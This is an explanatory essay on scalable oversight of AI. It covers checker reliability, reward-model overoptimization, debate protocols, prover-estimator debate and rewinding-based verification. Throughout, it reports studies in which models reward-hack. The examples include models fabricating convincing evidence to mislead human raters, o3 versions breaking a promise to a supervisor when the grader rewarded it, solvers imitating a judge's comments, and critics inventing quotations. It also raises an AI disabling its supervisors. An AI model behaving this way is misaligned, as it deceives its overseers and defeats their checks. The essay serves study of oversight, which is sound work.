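An unreliable checker can still be useful for choosing among many answers. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how useful in a simple case. A model produces N answers, and the checker picks the one it scores highest. Let G be an answer's true quality and P the checker's score, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ between them. Then

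$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Z,$$

where Z is the part of the quality that the checker's score doesn't reflect. Z is independent of P, so picking the highest P does nothing to Z, which still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\; \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)].$$

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with a perfect checker gains all of that, and selecting with a checker with ρ = 0.5 gains half, about 1.25. Gaining 2.5 with the weaker checker would take around two million answers instead of 100.

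That is a lot of extra computation, but the weaker checker keeps improving the result. If the formula always held, people could make up for a poor checker with enough computing power.

It doesn't hold in general. In one of the paper's tests, language models judged programs without running them. One judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true results, yet when choosing among 32 programs it did 74% as well as a perfect checker. Selection depends only on identifying the top programs, which this judge did well even though its scores were a poor guide overall.

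Results can also get worse as N grows. In a small test with programs of four instructions, a checker that had learned to score surface features picked better programs as N rose to about 512, then worse ones. At N = 2,048, its choices scored 0.10 on average, compared with 0.83 for a checker that ran the programs. In a larger version of the test, the learned checker's results levelled off instead of falling. The decline happens when the checker overrates some kind of bad answer and the search is wide enough to find such answers.

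### Training a model to satisfy its checker

Training puts more pressure on the checker than selection does, because the model learns to produce whatever the checker scores highly. Developers often train chatbots this way. They collect people's judgements of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it.

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and define true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. True quality first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score went on rising. For picking the best of n answers, the curve was

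$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Random noise of the kind in the previous formula slows the rise but can't cause the fall, so the imitations must have been wrong in ways that the language model could exploit. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later research found a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

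People can be exploited in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. They then asked people to assess the answers, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, people approved the answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose:

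| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The assessors spent about as long on the trained models' output as before, so they weren't getting careless. On the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the assessors wrote. Nobody had asked for this behavior. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less, so the problem came from a flaw in the original reward.

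These models had learned tricks that worked on one kind of checker. A more capable model might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such a model would be hard to identify because it would behave just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its developers. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the two copies then behave differently, each in the way its own documents describe the grader rewarding, the model is following the grader and not its developers.

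The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed it to finish the task. The versions broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
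| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like the better model. The team found the same tendency with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tests. In a separate experiment, models trained to cheat on tests followed the grader's preferences much more strongly than they had before that training.

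The o3 versions and their implanted beliefs are not typical of a released product, but the result still affects how much one can expect a better checker to help. Replacing a flawed reward model removes the tricks that worked on it, but a model that has learned to look for what the grader rewards can do the same with the new one.

### When the checker is sound

Optimising against a sound checker is different, because a model can raise its score only by meeting the specification more often. In Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, the checker that ran the programs kept selecting better ones as the number of candidates grew. Training against a fixed reward model, by contrast, raised the predicted score while the share of real tests passed fell by 90%. Updating the reward model during training with real results for a tenth of the programs made the final score six times as high as with the fixed model.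 This is a practical compromise when real results are too expensive to obtain for every answer.

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel is the clearest case of a sound checker. It gives no credit for a persuasive argument or for a proof that is nearly right. Training against it can still go wrong, for example through a bug in the kernel like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

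The other is the specification, which is harder to protect. If a model is rewarded for any theorem that it both states and proves, the easiest way to get more reward is to state weaker theorems, and the kernel will accept every proof. Someone outside the training process has to write the statement first, as Mathlib's volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Having another model write the specification brings back the gap between producing and checking, because writing a specification is a form of producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models are better at judging whether a given solution is acceptable than at listing everything that should count as acceptable, and that they give no sign when they leave something out. A check based on an incomplete list will reject good answers. Leaving out a requirement does more harm, because the check then accepts bad answers, and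 training will favour those answers if they are easier to produce.

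## Scalable oversight where no direct check exists

Some outputs come with no certificate, and no test or measurement can settle whether they are right. A supervisor can still question the system that produced them. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker checker to convince it that a claim is true. An honest prover must be able to get a true claim accepted, and the checker must almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

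### Two networks and a secret coin

The standard example concerns two networks, each with 50 points joined by links. They count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. An AI system claims that they differ, which is a universal claim: none of the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renumberings works. A checker who can't try them all can do this instead:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
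2. She renumbers its points at random and shows the system the result.
3. The system says which network she started from.
4. She repeats this with new coin tosses.

If the networks differ, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough system can always tell which. If they are the same, either network could have produced the copy with equal probability, so the system can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

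$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is below one in a million, however much computing power it has.

The checker has strong evidence for a universal claim that she couldn't settle alone, though she still doesn't know why the networks differ. Her evidence won't convince anyone else, because she could have told the system the answers beforehand. The test also requires her coin flips to stay secret, since a system that could predict them would pass every round even if the two networks were identical.

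By 1990 theorists had shown that interactive proofs can check the answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These proofs turn the computation into algebra, so the checker must know how the computation works. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that the classical results do not hold when some steps are black boxes, such as a person's judgement. Nobody can write "a doctor would find this summary misleading" as an equation. Theorists of scalable oversight therefore seek methods that use only the person's answers.

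### Debate between two models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to debate each other. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner exactly as much as it penalises the loser. Once trained, a model can answer questions without a debate.

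Counting primes shows why this might work. Suppose a model gives 26 as the number of primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also give a count for each half, and the two must add up to 26, so it gives 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The first count is right, so its opponent challenges the second. The model splits that range again, into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and the opponent challenges the 5. After at most seven splits, the dispute is about whether a single number, such as 99, is prime, and the judge can check that herself. For a billion billion numbers, 60 splits are enough, and the judge still only has to add, subtract and test one number.

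In general, write H(q, x, y) for the judge accepting statement x on question q after hearing the reply y. A model that speaks first can win a two-statement debate if

$$\exists x\; \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

that is, if it has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debates of moderate length can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge is a black box. A judge who sees one answer and no debate can settle only problems in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

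The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final point right. If an opponent could not have found a good reply, its silence is not evidence that none exists. Irving and colleagues base the practical case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they describe whether this is true as an empirical question. Guan and colleagues point out another strong assumption, that one of the two models argues for the truth.

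*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth but still make the debate unsafe by disclosing information in the transcript that it shouldn't.

### Debate in experiments

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a way to study oversight before models surpass everyone. Non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, and researchers use the experts' answers to measure how well the supervision worked. In the test, non-experts who could only chat with an unreliable model did better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

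In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with a debate and 60% without one, while weaker models acting as judges reached 76% and 48%. Some of that gain came from debaters quoting passages that the judges couldn't otherwise see. A Google DeepMind team tested debate the same year on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, and the results were much more mixed.

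Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and asked judges to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The share of correct choices changed as follows:

| Judge and method | Before | After |
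|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one model arguing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, while one-sided advice did not. But individual judges were still wrong about 40% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for random guessing, so their verdicts would be a very noisy signal for training a model. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but most of the paper's other weak model judges didn't improve either.

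*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when model judges do benefit from debate. The study paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's points instead of summarising them.

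Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. A good critique often contained a failing input, which a judge can confirm without a debate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a quick method, but it means these experiments barely test the theory of debate, which relies on long exchanges.

In the most important recent result, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that imitated the judge's own. With debate, in which a critic was trained alongside the solver, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45%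 of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on a task with no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to cheat. When critiques had no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long ones, so the team set limits of 150 words or fewer. When the team weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think models will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also note that mathematics may be an unusually favourable setting, since a persuasive but wrong argument is harder to recognise where no exact answer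 exists.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that a model claims RSA-896 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but until September 2026 nobody knew its factors. The model divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. The opponent picks a range, the model divides it into ten more, and they repeat this until one number is left. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the model wins with a false argument.

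In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, an honest debater facing a long, flawed argument can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the worry isn't only theoretical, since people debating physics problems in 2020 found that they could construct flawed arguments of this kind.

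One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the opponent has to do. The *prover* still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then picks one and states whether the estimate is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that claim. At the end a person judges a single small claim. The prover's reward for that last step is

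$$a\,(J - \hat p),$$

where p̂ is the estimate, J is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Take the ten ranges, with one false claim that neither model can locate, and suppose for simplicity that the person judges them directly. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains

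$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The estimator can still reject the argument as a whole, because its output also specifies that exactly one of the ten claims is false. The prover gains only if it has information missing from the estimator's numbers. The argument therefore no longer wins when neither model can find the flaw.

The method also rejects some correct arguments, because it requires arguments to be *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The method therefore rejects a true claim if every argument for it is unstable.

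The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator may need far more computing power than the prover. One factor in the bound is 2³ᑫ for q smaller claims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The definition of stability was hard to get right. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which three of its present authors found and fixed for the July 2026 revision.

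### Fifty papers out of ninety-nine

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problems with a simpler method whose guarantee covers every question. In the paper's example, an AI agent defends a research paper that relies on an assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it.

Suppose the agent claims that 66 of them do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that doesn't know where the flaws are can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of hitting a false claim. The debate then continues on that paper.

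If the agent claims only 50 papers, a single false claim overturns the conclusion, and the critic might have to examine all 50. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and the agent loses. To win, the agent must therefore find an argument that survives a few errors.

The critic is less likely to catch a false claim with each added level of detail. If the debate goes through three levels like this one, the critic reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 64 attempts. In 300 attempts, it has a 99% chance of reaching at least one, and a person has to judge only 300 small claims. Checking every claim at the bottom would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000.

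Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To do much better, researchers would have to assume something about how people's judgements relate to one another. The saving disappears for an argument that needs every one of its steps, such as most mathematical proofs, though mathematicians have proof checkers for those.

### Solutions written for a weaker reader

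Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding an opponent. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how OpenAI did this with three models and school mathematics problems. OpenAI rewarded an "honest" model for correct solutions that a small checker model accepted, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that it accepted. It used the known answers to train the checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

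The team then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, people judged the honest model's solutions more accurately and faster. When the team trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell.

But the easily checked solutions were correct less often. Leike says the model fell "quite far short" of what it could achieve when trained for correctness alone. He suspects part of the loss was avoidable, because the model had to do its thinking in the same text that the checker read. It could instead think privately and then write a clean solution.

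This result seems to be the opposite of Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human approval taught models to mislead people. But OpenAI's checker was trained on correct answers, so it could adapt to the sneaky model's tricks. Developers can't train a checker this way directly on tasks with no known answers. For those tasks, the method depends on the model still writing as clearly as it learned to on problems that people can grade.

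### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues observe that a developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another. This is similar to a police officer questioning two suspects in separate rooms so that neither can adjust a story to fit the other's. The restored model has no record of the first question, so that question can't affect its answer to the second.

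Their method, like the earlier and less efficient one in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), does not need an honest model. Suppose a long computation uses millions of small judgements. The model states the result and commits to an answer for each judgement. The checker uses error-correcting codes to confirm that these answers would lead to the stated result, while reading only a tiny part of the record. She also picks a few of the judgements at random and makes them herself.

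The second step works only if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgements are wrong. A false result then requires more than that share of wrong answers, and the chance that t random samples miss them all is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

With ε = 0.31 and t = 76, this is less than one in a trillion.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that sees only six pixels at a time made the small judgements, and the result was their majority vote. The checker needed about 76 judgements whether the vote had 256 of them or 67 million. The test shows little more than that the method runs, because anyone can estimate a majority by sampling votes, without a prover. The method is meant for computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers, and the test did not include any such computation.

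Rewinding doesn't depend on the model being honest, but its guarantee fails if the model can save notes to a file or website that the developer doesn't reset. The guarantee also covers only whether the model reported the judgements and combined them correctly. If the people or classifiers making those judgements tend to err in the same direction, the checker will confirm the wrong result.

### Can people evaluate alignment research done by AI?

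Many developers hope to use AI to solve the problem of supervising AI. In the same talk, Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, they need a system that is slightly better than they are at alignment research and that they can trust enough to use its results on the next system. People would judge its research, with help from AI critics, instead of doing their own. Leike claims that evaluation is easier than generation, "in particular for alignment research".

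He admits that the field rarely has ground truth, and some of his own evidence is discouraging. In one experiment, people judged whether programs were correct, with and without a critic that points out bugs. They did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been noise. In another, OpenAI trained large models on labels from small ones. This worked fairly well on standard language tasks, but the large models were little better than the small ones at predicting which answers people prefer.

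Debate is itself a piece of alignment research, and it doesn't fit Leike's claim well. Three people proposed it in one 2018 paper, and eight years later researchers are still working out whether it helps. A supervisor can, however, keep only the ideas she can evaluate, as long as those are enough to make the next system safe. Wentworth's argument about the one property that nobody can check is a reason to think they won't be enough.

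The claim is plausible for much of the field's daily work, which resembles cases with good checks. If an AI researcher reports an input that makes a model evade its monitor, anyone can try the input, just as they can test a reported software flaw. If it reports that a new training method reduces cheating, people can repeat the training and use tests it has never seen. If it proves a theorem about debate, Lean can check the proof, and people can concentrate on whether the assumptions, such as stability, hold in practice.

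The claim that a system will behave safely in every future situation resembles the claim that no input makes a program fail, except that nobody can list the inputs or say exactly what counts as a failure. By the same arithmetic as for Utah's prescriptions, a system that passes 30,000 tests without a serious failure could still fail seriously once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a day if it handles a million tasks daily. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way when it detects a test.

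Late evidence can still improve a medical screening programme, but it is no use if an AI system's first serious failure is to disable the people or programs that supervise it. Trials on earlier systems would help only if the next system resembled them, and it may not, because developers plan to make each system more capable than the last.

Leike also argues that getting the full ability out of models would largely solve deception. If misbehaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor as capable as the system it watches should catch it. But this again relies on checking being easier than producing, here when the system being checked chooses its behaviour to escape the check.

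The mathematics of debate does suggest how to build a safety argument that people could check more easily. Doubts add up when an argument has to rule out every danger, as in the earlier example of 20 ways to cause harm. Suppose an argument relies instead on five safeguards, any one of which would prevent disaster. If each claim about a safeguard has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the safeguards tend to fail together. Such an argument is also much easier to attack in a debate, because if the system isn't safe, all five claims are false and a critic can challenge any of them.

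Such a debate still has to end in a claim that a person can judge, like "This safeguard stopped the attack we tried." A person can't judge the claim that the safeguard will stop every attack by a more capable system, and so far nobody has found a way to break it down into claims that a person can judge.
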